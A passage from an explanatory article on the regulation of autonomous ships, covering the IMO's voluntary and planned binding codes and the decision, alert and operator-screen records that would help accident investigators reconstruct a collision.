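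The U.S. Coast Guard's June 2026 instruction, *Oversight of Unmanned Autonomous and Remote Control Operations*, calls the Code a key step but says it does not directly apply to the operations the instruction covers. The Coast Guard expects to gain experience from consistent oversight of those operations while the technology and the law develop. A company that wants to use the same display on an American domestic vessel and on a cargo ship in international trade may therefore face two sets of questions.

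The voluntary period is meant to produce experience for a binding code. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* gives the timetable:

- **December 2026:** the committee sets up a working group to plan how to gather experience with the voluntary Code.
- **2028:** work on the mandatory code begins.
- **By 1 July 2030:** the IMO expects to adopt it.
- **1 January 2032:** it enters into force.

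As of October 2026, the December session has not taken place. If its plan has governments collect only accident reports, they will learn little about explanations, because there are few autonomous ships and collisions are rare. Data on response times, rejected manoeuvres and simulator trial results would accumulate much faster. These data would also suit an industry that, according to Kei, is turning from fully uncrewed ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones.

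### What to record for accident investigators

Suppose own ship follows its plan to 060° and hits the drifting boat. Investigators will want to know whether the system or the operator could have detected the boat. Under the Code, a ship's systems should keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to restore a complete record of the ship's operation, including remote control and automated decision-making. Investigators can request these data. The ship also needs a voyage data recorder, the equivalent of an aircraft's black box, and the remote operations centre needs tamper-proof storage.

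This provision of the Code does not mention explanations. A complete record of the software's decision could leave out what the operator saw, so the designer should specify that this be recorded too. The records in the table would be enough to answer the main questions about the collision.

| Record | What investigators could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Sensor data, including the camera pictures | Whether any sensor had picked up the boat |
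| Every manoeuvre considered, its costs, and the software version | Why the system chose 060° |
| The operator's screen as displayed, including opened layers and spoken alerts | Whether the operator could have seen the boat or the missing box |
| Times at which the alert was sent, shown and acknowledged | How much of the time budget was left |
| Orders as sent and as received, with the station in control | Whether the operator objected, and whether the ship received the objection |

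The system should store the wording of each explanation exactly as it appeared. Regenerating it later from the planner's costs is risky because an updated text template could produce a different sentence from the same figures. For a neural network, the record should include its exact version and all its inputs so that investigators can run it again.

The rejected manoeuvres take up too little storage space to justify leaving them out of the records. If a planner compares 100 candidates every five seconds and stores seven four-byte cost values for each, 30 days of these values take up about 1.5 gigabytes. Images of the operator's screen need far more space, but the system could instead save the displayed items and their positions and redraw the screen afterwards.

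The ship and the centre each record their own events, so both should use a common time source and record the measured delay of the link between them. If their clocks differ by 30 seconds, nobody can tell whether an objection logged at 2:20 was sent before or after the turn began.

Thirty days is also a short time to keep records for any purpose other than investigating an accident. A company that kept records of rejected manoeuvres and unanswered alerts for several years could see whether its operators questioned the system less often as they grew used to it. A fall in rejections could mean that operators had come to rely on the system too much or that the software had improved, so it would be a good reason to repeat the trial with planted faults.
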